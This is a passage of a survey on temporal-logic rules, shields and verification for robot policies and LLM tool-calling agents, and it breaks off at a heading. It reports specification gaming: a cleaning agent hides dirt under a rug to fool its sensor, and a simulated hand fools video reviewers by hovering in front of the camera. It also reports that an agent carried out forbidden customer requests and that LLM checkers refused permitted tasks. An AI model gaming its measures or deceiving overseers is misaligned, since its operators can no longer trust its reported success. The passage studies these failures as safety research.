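When a detector is right 99 per cent of the time, about a third of its reports may still be false. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, a robot is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the detector reports 198 of them. It also gives a false report on 106 of the other 10,600 visits, or 1 per cent. Of the 304 reports, 198 are true, or 65 per cent.

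Errors also accumulate over a run, as small risks do, and a single error can leave a reward machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, as the labelling function. They calculate beliefs using the model's measured error rate for each label and some physical facts. For example, a locked drawer can't be open, so a false report of an open drawer has less effect. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with five training runs per task. The table shows how often the arm actually completed the task.

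| Task | Labels taken at face value | Belief with physical facts | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put a cube in the drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put a cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

A simpler belief without the physical facts did no better than taking the labels at face value. Even the full method recovered less than half of the loss on the second task. That task was the only one that depended on recognising a closed drawer and window, which the model did least reliably. In a separate grid world, both methods succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time on two tasks when no labels were flipped. Flipping 2 per cent of the labels at random reduced success to 55 and 70 per cent with labels taken at face value, and to 79 and 85 per cent with the belief.

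The method needs some correctly labelled runs to measure the error rates. It also treats errors at successive steps as independent, so the digging problem could return. If the model always misclassifies a certain pose of the arm as "drawer closed", holding that pose would strengthen the belief at every step. The arm learned from a fixed set of recordings, so it could not search for such poses, but a robot that learns by trial and error could.

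### Corrections from people

The most direct way to find a missing clause is to have people review runs that satisfy the formula and pick out the ones they dislike. They then add the clause and retrain the agent. If 1 per cent of satisfying runs contain the unwanted behaviour, a reviewer who picks runs at random has to watch about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, so it makes sense to start with runs that look unusual or finish suspiciously fast.

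*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes one such correction. A cleaning agent can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor reads a covered cell as clean. When trained on the sensor's reading, the agent covered two patches of dirt, delivered none, and scored 23 out of 24. Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending a run with undelivered dirt, and added demonstrations of carrying dirt to the bin. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, and its sensor score was again 23.

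The penalty exactly measures the gap between the sensor's reading and real cleaning, but only because Osei designed the world and knew both ways of cheating. Even then, the corrected agent finished its run holding a patch of dirt it hadn't delivered. In a real office, the agent might push dirt under a cupboard, and nobody would write a penalty for that until someone found the dirt.

Reviewers can be deceived as well. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which people trained a simulated hand to grasp an object by judging videos of its behaviour. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

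### Learning the rule from examples

Demonstrations can supply rules that nobody thought to write. Suppose people steer the warehouse robot to the shelf 20 times. In every run the robot never touches a trolley, stays at least 0.9 metres from everyone, and happens to pass to the left of a pillar. A program that searches for formulas true of all 20 runs could find "never touch a trolley", which would have saved the bottles, but it could equally find "always pass to the left of the pillar". The runs are consistent with any minimum distance up to 0.9 metres, so the program can't infer from them that the author would accept 0.5.

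More demonstrations would help with the pillar, but a learner can't use them to distinguish between rules whose conditions never arise. If no demonstrator ever spills anything, "whenever there is a spill, fetch a mop" and "whenever there is a spill, drive away" both fit every run vacuously. One response is to keep several candidate rules. Li and colleagues cite work by Shah et al. (2020) that represents the desired behaviour as a probability distribution over LTL formulas instead of a single formula.

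Parac, Nodari and colleagues learn reward machines from the agent's own episodes, which is harder because early episodes mostly fail. Each episode comes with a reliable mark of success, failure or neither, but the labels within it are noisy. A logic-based learning program looks for a small machine that explains the episodes, with a penalty for each one it leaves unexplained. Because a rare episode may be noise, its penalty is low and the program may ignore it. This is worrying for safety rules, since the evidence for one may be a single accident. To retain rare cases it has already learned, the method generates extra examples from the previous machine.

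The method worked when agents had to visit up to three places in order, with 80 per cent confidence in each detection. Performance began to fall at four places and dropped drastically at five. If the detections are independent, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five are correct, so the program gets few examples of success without detection errors.

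## Limits of scale

Most of the robots in these experiments move on small grids or in simulators with a few variables. The methods can fail on larger problems in several ways, because the number of states, the length of the history, the size of the automaton and the number of possible plans all grow separately.

### Too many states

To build a shield, a program works backwards through the states of a model. Suppose ten variables describe a robot and its surroundings, and the engineer divides the range of each into 100 cells. The model then has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ states. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to examine them all, and with an eleventh variable it would take 100 times as long.

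The engineer can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater in the hot-water example. But for a robot among people, many variables affect safety. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which presents a method for learning shields from data, covers only finite sets of actions and states that are discrete or have few dimensions, because such guarantees are currently tractable only in those cases.

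The numbers are larger if the robot can't observe the full state, because the shield then has to consider sets of possible states. A grid of 64 cells has 2⁶⁴ − 1 such sets, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into parts and computes a shield for each. A quarter of the grid has 16 cells and only 65,535 sets, although each part must also include cells just across the border so that the robot can cross safely, which adds more sets. Computing a single shield often fails beyond about 10,000 states, while the compositional method handled models 100 times larger. It works only if the problem divides naturally, for example into separate rooms.

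### Long histories and large automata

An agent that relies on past readings needs more of them as the formula's horizon grows. With a horizon of 70 seconds, ten readings per second and 12 numbers per reading, a neural network has about 8,400 inputs. A network can handle that many, but learning which of them matter is harder, as it was for Bozkurt and colleagues' agents, which used 500 past readings. Timed automata avoid the long input by storing clock values instead of past readings.

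The automaton can also become too large. In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton for an LTL formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Suppose a robot scans parcels, each with a code of n binary digits, and a customer then asks for one code. The rule is that the robot must already have scanned that code. A formula can compare the codes digit by digit, so it stays fairly short. But the states of a deterministic automaton have to record the whole set of codes scanned so far, because the customer could ask for any code.

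| Digits in a code | Possible codes | Sets to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A nondeterministic automaton can be much smaller, because it can guess which parcel the customer will ask for and store only that code. An agent in training can't make that guess reliably. Practical rules are usually far from this worst case, and the errand, for example, needed only three automaton states.

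### Planning with yes-or-no variables

An engineer who has equations for a robot's motion can directly compute a trajectory that satisfies the temporal logic formula, instead of training a policy. The standard method is mixed-integer programming, which searches over continuous variables, such as positions, and variables that must be 0 or 1.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) shows how this works for "eventually". Each time t gets a yes-or-no variable δₜ, and M is a very large number. The score ρ must satisfy three conditions:

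- ρ is at least the margin at every time.
- ρ is at most the margin at time t plus M(1 − δₜ), for every t.
- At least one δₜ is 1.

In the original warehouse run, the best shelf margin is 0.2, at time 4. Setting δ₄ to 1 forces ρ to be exactly 0.2. At the other times, δₜ is 0 and M makes the upper limit on ρ too high to matter. If the solver set δ₃ to 1 instead, ρ would have to be both at least 0.2 and at most −0.1, which is impossible.

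With one yes-or-no variable for each of 10 predicates at each of 100 steps, the program has 1,000 variables and about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once, and some encodings need variables only where the formula offers a choice, but worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

In *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026) measured where this becomes impractical. Each simulated robot had to register at one of three charging stations and then reach a goal within 12 steps, without hitting an obstacle or another robot. Plans covered 20 steps. The researchers ran SCIP, an open-source mixed-integer solver, ten times for each number of robots, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

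| Robots | SCIP runs that found a plan | SCIP's mean time when successful | Time with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 132 s | 17 s |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 563 s | 13 s |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | 1,301 s | 65 s |
| 6 | 3 of 10 | 2,098 s | 42 s |
| 7 | 2 of 10 | 6,492 s | 76 s |
| 8 | 1 of 10 | 5,046 s | 135 s |

The new method fixes all the choices before it optimises the motion. For example, it might decide that a robot registers at station 2 at step 5 and reaches goal 3 at step 12. With eight robots, each has 7 registration times, 3 stations, 12 possible delays and 8 goals, or 2,016 options, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations for the group. The method can't try them all, so it first computes a rough trajectory with a log-sum-exp score and then tries the combinations that this trajectory comes closest to satisfying. In ten variations of the eight-robot problem, the first combination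 failed five times, but the method never needed more than six attempts. The search could take far longer if the rough trajectory were a worse guide.

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) compared three solvers on 720 random problems in which robots move between regions of a map. The commercial solver Gurobi ran out of time on 25 problems, Z3 on 41 and SCIP on 249. Z3 reasons directly about "and" and "or" instead of translating them into yes-or-no variables. It did best relative to the others on long plans with few robots, and when a route became blocked, it usually found a new plan in less than half the time it took to find the original plan. At least 541 of the problems had no solution, so the test mostly measured how well the solvers recognise impossible tasks.

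If a formula consists of tasks in sequence, the planner can handle them one at a time. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) gives an example in which this reduces the longest plan from 50 steps to 11. With ten predicates, the planner would need about 110 binary variables instead of 500. However, the robot may finish one task in a bad position for the next.

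### A theorem about rules with no time limit

Learning also has a limit that faster computers can't remove. A common standard for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because those are unknown.

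*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula can be learned to this standard in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. "*Clear* now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually *dock*" and "always *clear*" don't.

The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with a red button and a green button, and its task is "eventually *dock*". In the red warehouse, each press of the red button sends the robot to the dock with probability p, and each press of the green button sends it to a locked room with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can press again. In the green warehouse, the buttons' effects are swapped. A robot that always presses the correct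 button is certain to reach the dock eventually, however small p is.

The robot eventually leaves the junction, and the press that moves it is correct in one warehouse and wrong in the other. Any policy's success probabilities in the two warehouses therefore add up to 1, and they cannot both be above one half. So for any ε below one half, a policy can be good enough in at most one warehouse.

Now suppose the learner presses buttons N times and nothing happens, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N. Its records look the same in both warehouses, so it can only guess. In at least one warehouse, its chance of returning a bad policy is therefore at least half of (1 − p)^N. Keeping this below δ requires

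N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 22 presses if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both warehouses have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so no bound based on the number of states and actions alone can hold for every p.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other formula whose truth cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. For each one, there is either a trace that satisfies the formula as long as a pattern repeats but could violate it at any later time, or a trace that violates the formula but could still come to satisfy it. They label the states of the two environments to match these traces. They also tested existing algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a good policy rose sharply as p fell.

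An agent may find the best policy for such a rule quickly, but without knowing more about the environment, nobody can say after a given number of samples that it has. The theorem doesn't imply that agents usually fail to learn these rules.

### Why deadlines help, and other replies

When time advances in steps, the theorem doesn't apply to STL formulas whose intervals are all bounded, because very rare events hardly affect these formulas. If the robot has 100 steps to reach the dock and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about 0.01 per cent of the time, so a learner that picks the wrong button loses almost nothing. More generally, an event with probability p per step has a chance of at most 100p of happening within 100 steps, so the learner can ignore events that are rare enough. The PAC result for these formulas assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't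 directly cover a robot with continuous positions.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which every run's score is known to within that tolerance. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, so they are learnable. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, everything after the first 688 steps adds less than 0.1 to the return. But no discounted reward machine is faithful to the formula in every environment, so the agent may be learning a slightly different objective.

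In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) recommends writing the specification itself in a discounted logic, which keeps much of LTL's expressiveness and is PAC-learnable. Reinforcement learning researchers have largely overlooked this option. The designer would have to accept that a late success counts for less than an early one.

Another reply is to give the learner information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a recurrence time T, which is long enough for a run to show its long-term behaviour. Under every policy whose choices depend only on the current state, a run of length T must, with probability at least 1 − ε, reach a group of states that it can never leave and visit each of them at least twice.

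The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from runs of length T. It treats any rarely tried action as certain to lead to success, which encourages the agent to try it. The algorithm stops when the current policy can no longer reach a rarely tried action within T steps. The number of samples grows only polynomially with T and the other quantities, but the user has to supply T.

Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for users who know only the smallest transition probability. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps. The true T may be much smaller, but a user who had to rely on the bound couldn't run the algorithm.

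Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, guess the smallest probability instead. They study tasks of reaching a target state, to which other LTL tasks can be reduced. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2^k, and sets both ε and δ to 1/2^k. If the true minimum is 0.001, the assumption holds from stage 10 onwards. The failure chances of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. ε eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, after which every successful stage returns an optimal policy. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the user can't tell when that point has come.

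### Proving that a finished policy is safe

An engineer may not need a guarantee about learning if they can prove afterwards that the trained policy obeys the rule. Manganaris and colleagues describe three main approaches, and those that scale better support fewer kinds of rule.

| Approach | Rules it can handle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | a wide range of temporal formulas | the finite model is often unrealistic and can grow explosively |
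| Reachability | mostly "reach this region and avoid that one" | usually needs an accurate model; errors accumulate |
| Certificate functions | staying in a safe region, or settling at a point or path | a learned certificate may be wrong |

Discrete abstraction replaces the robot and its policy with a finite model and checks every possible run. One early study verified a neural network that steered a simulated two-dimensional drone with a laser scanner. The study assumed linear equations of motion and a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose output is therefore piecewise linear.

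Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach next. If none of these sets touches the forbidden region, the policy is safe for the period covered. But the computed sets can become much larger than the sets of states the robot can actually reach.

Suppose a robot starts between 1.4 and 1.6 metres from a stationary person. Each second, its policy moves it halfway to a point 0.6 metres from the person, so it can never come closer than 0.6 metres. A simple program calculates the range of possible movements and subtracts it from the range of possible distances, without recording that the largest movements happen only at the largest distances.

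| After | True range of distances | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.4 to 1.6 m | 1.4 to 1.6 m |
| 1 s | 1.0 to 1.1 m | 0.9 to 1.2 m |
| 2 s | 0.8 to 0.85 m | 0.6 to 1.05 m |
| 3 s | 0.7 to 0.725 m | 0.375 to 1.05 m |

After three seconds, the program can't rule out a violation of the half-metre rule, although none is possible. Newer tools approximate the network with polynomials, which preserve more of the relation between distance and movement. Even so, Manganaris and colleagues report that this kind of analysis has succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars. In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues extended the analysis to STL. They built a network that maps a starting state to the robustness of the resulting run, then checked whether any starting state gives a negative value.

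A certificate function, such as a barrier function, proves a property without computing the reachable states. Engineers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate using recorded runs, without an explicit model, and this scales better than the other two approaches. But the network may violate the required conditions in states that the data didn't cover. A solver can search for such states, but this adds back some of the computation that the certificate avoided.

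### Transformer and diffusion policies

Many newer robot policies are diffusion models or transformers. Manganaris and colleagues find that many verification tools work only on shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise-linear units. They cite early attempts to apply reachability analysis to the newer types, but say that current tools often cannot analyze these policies.

Several features of a policy can make the analysis harder. A transformer multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its output isn't piecewise linear. A diffusion policy runs its network repeatedly for each action, so approximation errors can grow further. If the policy uses a camera, the proof also needs a model of every image the camera could produce in each situation.

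Shields and certificates can sometimes check a network's actions instead of analysing the network itself. But Delgrange points out that such methods either need an accurate model of the safety-relevant surroundings, need fully known, differentiable equations of motion, or don't scale to large problems. For a large policy in an open environment, the practical options are mostly tests.

### Searching for a failure

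*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines falsification as finding a starting state and a series of inputs for which a simulated system violates an STL formula. The usual method is to minimize robustness. In the warehouse, a program could vary where a person starts and how fast they walk. If one simulation scores 0.2 and another 0.05, the program tries more cases like the second until it finds a negative score.

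Because robustness isn't smooth and the simulator may not provide gradients, researchers often use methods that need only each run's score, including random variation and reinforcement learning. One paper studies the use of language models to run the search, with a car's automatic transmission as its running example. Manganaris and colleagues also describe searches that try to activate as many parts of the policy's network as possible.

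A program can search for runs that violate a temporal logic formula whatever the size of the policy, as long as someone can simulate the policy. A violating run proves that the simulated system can fail, and an engineer can replay it to find out why. If the search finds nothing, the policy may still be unsafe, because the program may have looked in the wrong places or the simulator may leave out what causes failures in the real warehouse.

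### How many successful runs are enough?

Random testing can support a claim about how often the policy fails. If the true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that q is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs enough runs that a policy with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

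0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

The 0.1 per cent claim requires 2,995 runs without a failure. If each run takes a minute, the test lasts about 50 hours. A limit of one failure in a million runs would require about 3 million successful runs, or 5.7 years of continuous testing on one robot. If the tester had planned to allow one failure, the 0.1 per cent claim would need about 4,700 runs.

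The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method works equally well for a small controller and a transformer with billions of parameters. But, as with conformal bounds, the result applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew the runs. Suppose all 2,995 runs took place on quiet shifts, and one run in ten after deployment takes place on a busy shift. The policy could pass the test and then fail on every busy shift, for an overall failure rate of at least 10 per cent.

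Retraining also requires a new test. If a team tests ten policies in turn, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent, each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A team that keeps retraining until a policy passes can't claim 95 per cent confidence unless it makes the test stricter to account for the repeated attempts. Runs from a falsification search don't count towards the 2,995 runs, because the search chose their conditions instead of drawing them at random from normal use.

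## Temporal rules for agents built on large models

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Developers train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, without any formula. An engineer can still score its runs with STL, even though current tools can rarely prove anything about such a large network. To make its behaviour satisfy a formula, the engineer has to either train the model to take the formula as an input or build the formula into the software around it.

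### Completing a task unsafely

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses STL to measure how often VLA models complete a task unsafely. It tests 24 models on LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, two sets of simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks normally scored only on whether the robot finishes. It adds eight kinds of rule, including limits of 200 newtons on contact forces, 5 millimetres on the movement of objects that aren't part of the task, and 15 degrees on the tilt of a held object. A rule doesn't apply if the task requires breaking it, as when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

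Fifteen models completed more than 90 per cent of the LIBERO tasks, but they broke a rule in 18 to 28 per cent of their runs. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs broke a rule. More capable models weren't always safer. On LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but 72.0 per cent of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4 per cent of OpenVLA-7B's.

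Fan and colleagues also measure severity, using a score that handles rules with different units. They divide the amount by which a run breaks each rule by a fixed amount for that rule, cap the result at 1 and take the score of the worst rule. For contact force, the limit and the divisor are both 200 newtons, so forces of 201, 300 and 500 newtons score 0.005, 0.5 and 1. The designer chooses the divisors, so 0.5 for force doesn't mean the same harm as 0.5 for tilt.

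OpenVLA-7B had the smallest share of runs that were successful but unsafe, 10.8 per cent, yet its average severity was the third worst. Many of its unsafe runs also failed the task, so a count of unsafe successes leaves them out. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a second benchmark, likewise found that weaker models fail more dangerously. SafeVLA-Bench has no people in its scenes, so it can't test a rule such as keeping half a metre away from them.

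### A formula as an input

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, adapted a VLA model called π0.5 to take an STL formula alongside the images and the instruction. A small network, the encoder, converts the formula's tree of operators and predicates into a few vectors, which the model processes together with the images and words. Training has three steps:

1. The encoder learns to predict the robustness of recorded trajectories under many formulas.
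2. The whole model learns to imitate recorded runs that satisfied a given formula.
3. The model learns from pairs of runs of the same task, one that satisfied the formula and one that violated it, to favour the first.

The tests used a simulated drone in ten warehouses. Its instructions were to visit regions in a certain order, and the formulas restricted its coordinates over time. The table compares Logic-VLA with the original policy, which never received the formula, and with two other training methods.

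| Policy | Formula satisfied | Task completed | Mean robustness | Formula satisfied, new structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.3% | 90.5% | −0.35 | 56.8% |
| Imitation only | 61.7% | 87.2% | 0.49 | 64.5% |
| Imitation plus smoothed robustness, double weight | 78.8% | 45.0% | 2.33 | 81.8% |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0% | 89.0% | 0.81 | 82.0% |

The policy trained directly on smoothed robustness had nearly three times Logic-VLA's mean robustness, but it satisfied the formula slightly less often and completed about half as many tasks. Expected robustness and satisfaction probability therefore also diverge in a large pretrained model. Learning from pairs partly avoids this divergence because it does not further reward the model for widening a margin that is already positive.

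Wang and colleagues report formula satisfaction and task completion separately. The two rates imply that Logic-VLA achieved both in at least 71 per cent of runs on familiar formulas. The method does not guarantee that a given run will satisfy its formula. The tests used only predicates about the drone's own position, so they do not show whether the model could follow a rule about people it has to find in the image.

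Writing the formula as text in the instruction, without the encoder, gave a satisfaction rate of 66.5 per cent on familiar formulas. The gap between the two methods was smaller on familiar structures with new numbers, where the rate was 70.1 per cent with text and 74.8 per cent with the encoder.

### Trajectories from images and a formula

*GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network specifically to produce trajectories from STL formulas. The network takes as input two camera images, the robot's own state and the formula's tree. The tree gives each object a label but no coordinates, so the network has to locate the objects in the images. Like a diffusion model, it produces a plan from random noise. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, takes new images and plans again.

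Liu and colleagues tested 128 formulas in each of five simulated environments. They count a formula as solved if any of K attempts satisfies it. The table gives their results for a simulated car alongside those of S-MSP (another planner that uses images and STL) and a version of Logic-VLA that they adapted to the car.

| Attempts (K) | S-MSP | Logic-VLA, adapted | GraF-VTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
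| 128 | 7.8% | 14.1% | 51.6% |
| 1,024 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 64.1% |

A real robot usually gets one attempt, so the first row matters most unless something can pick out a good plan before the robot moves. Even after 1,024 attempts, 36 per cent of the formulas remained unsolved. If every attempt at every formula had an independent 17.2 per cent chance of success, 128 attempts would solve almost all of them, so some formulas are close to impossible for this network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't guarantee satisfaction or show that the robot could select the right plan.

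Logic-VLA satisfied 75 to 82 per cent of formulas in its own tests and 1.6 per cent here. The two sets of tests used different robots, tasks and adaptation, and the drone's formulas were easy enough that a policy that never received them still satisfied about half. Satisfaction rates from different papers therefore can't show how these methods rank.

### Letting a model write the specification

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, to write the specification and leaves the movements to a conventional planner. From the instruction and an image, GPT-5.4 writes one STL formula for the whole task, using predicates from a fixed list. Software splits the formula into subtasks, such as opening a drawer and then picking up a bowl, and attaches every "always" rule to each subtask. The planner finds a collision-free path, and a controller adjusts the movement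 ten times a second to raise the smoothed robustness over the next 1.6 seconds. If the robot breaks a safety rule or misses a deadline, a monitor sends the failed requirement and a log of recent robustness values to GPT-5.4, which revises the plan.

The main test added requirements such as forbidden regions, waiting times and deadlines to 49 LIBERO tasks.

| System | Task completed | Broke a requirement | Completed without breaking any |
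|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, a small VLA model | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| STeP with a cost function instead of STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

STeP read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, while a VLA model has to work from images, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The version without STL usually failed at the task itself, so broken requirements only partly explain its low score. STeP also did better than the version without STL on all four types of task on a real robot arm with a depth camera. It completed 82 per cent of the ordinary LIBERO tasks, against 97 per cent for π0.5. But when researchers moved the objects or changed the goals, STeP completed 54 to 89 per cent in five of six settings, where no other system exceeded 38 per cent.

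The robustness log helped STeP recover from failures. In one test, a ketchup bottle stopped a drawer from closing, and the log recorded that the drawer was stuck at a fixed opening. With the log and up to three chances to replan, STeP closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with four without the log.

STeP doesn't guarantee satisfaction either. Because the controller looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, it can wait when the robot is early but can do little when the robot is late. The monitor scores the robot against the formula that GPT-5.4 wrote, so if that formula is wrong, the robot can disobey the instruction and still get a positive score.

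### Checking a tool call before it runs

Software agents built on large language models (LLMs) act through tool calls, short pieces of structured text that name a function and its arguments, such as a call to refund 30 dollars on a certain order. A program that reads each call before it runs can act as a shield, enforcing rules such as "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund."

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system of this kind called Agent-C. One of its rules is that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer successfully, and the order must belong to that customer. Each call goes through a loop:

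1. The LLM generates a function name and arguments.
2. Agent-C checks the arguments' types and fetches any facts the rules need, such as the order's owner.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of past calls and translates the record and the rules into one logical formula.
4. A solver checks whether any continuation of the record could satisfy the rules.
5. If one could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the LLM generates another.
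6. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the record instead, and the LLM continues from there.

Kamath and colleagues call a record compliant if some continuation could still satisfy the rules. They prove that if the record is compliant and the loop returns a call, the record stays compliant. They also prove that every session that ends normally is compliant. No calls can follow a normal ending, so the record must then satisfy the rules as it stands. For example, an agent that has to close every file it opens may have a file open during a session, but the session can't end normally until the agent closes it. The theorem doesn't cover sessions that end in an error.

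This is weaker than the water-tank shield's guarantee. That shield allowed an action only if the agent could still keep the rule afterwards, whatever happened. Agent-C allows an action if at least one possible continuation would keep the rules, however unlikely that continuation is. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, but a manager must approve the confirmation first. Agent-C allows the refund because the manager might approve the confirmation later. If the manager refuses, the session can't end normally. Rules that only require one action to come before another don't cause this problem, because the agent can always stop without breaking them.

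The tests used τ-bench, in which an LLM plays a customer, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Agent | Retail: complied | Retail: complied and completed | Airline: complied | Airline: complied and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
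| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The theorem predicts full compliance, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose for every model, and rose most for the weakest. In 17 further retail tests, the customer tried to obtain something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29 per cent of these tests on its own and in none with Agent-C. The extra checking raised the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may break fewer rules without Agent-C.

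### Contracts between an agent and its surroundings

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which checks calls with automata instead of a solver. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent, both written in LTL for finite traces. For example, a contract can assume that the authorisation service gives valid information, and require the agent to get approval before any refund and to refund no more than 42 dollars. ContrAgent would block a 50-dollar refund and report to the LLM which contract the call would have broken. An operator can also see whether the agent or the authorisation service was at fault.

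Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second LLM checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

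The main drawback of the LLM-based methods for blocking forbidden tasks was that they also refused permitted ones. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent, but its completion rate for permitted tasks fell to 68 per cent.

They also used contracts to grade recorded runs from another benchmark, τ²-bench. Almost all of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Under true-or-false grading, breaking this rule counts the same as sending a refund to the wrong account.

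### What a margin could mean for a tool call

Some rules for tool calls contain numbers. With a limit of 42 dollars, a refund of 50 has a margin of −8. ContrAgent makes this comparison but records only whether the refund is within the limit. A tool call contains the exact amount, so the margin doesn't have to allow for sensor error and would be more useful as a measure of severity. With the scale from SafeVLA-Bench and a fixed amount of 42 dollars, a refund of 50 would score 0.19 and any refund of 84 or more would score 1.

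Deadlines are closer to the robot's case. If an identity check is valid for 15 minutes and the agent issues the refund 14 minutes after the check, a further delay of more than a minute would break the rule.

Whether the agent verified the customer at all is harder to express as a margin. A designer could count the missing calls that would repair the record, but a refund without an identity check and a refund without a courtesy message are both one call short. A confidence score from the identity check measures uncertainty about who the customer is, not compliance with the rule. Most ordering rules should probably be evaluated as true or false, and the designer should rank their importance separately.

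### False content in a permitted call

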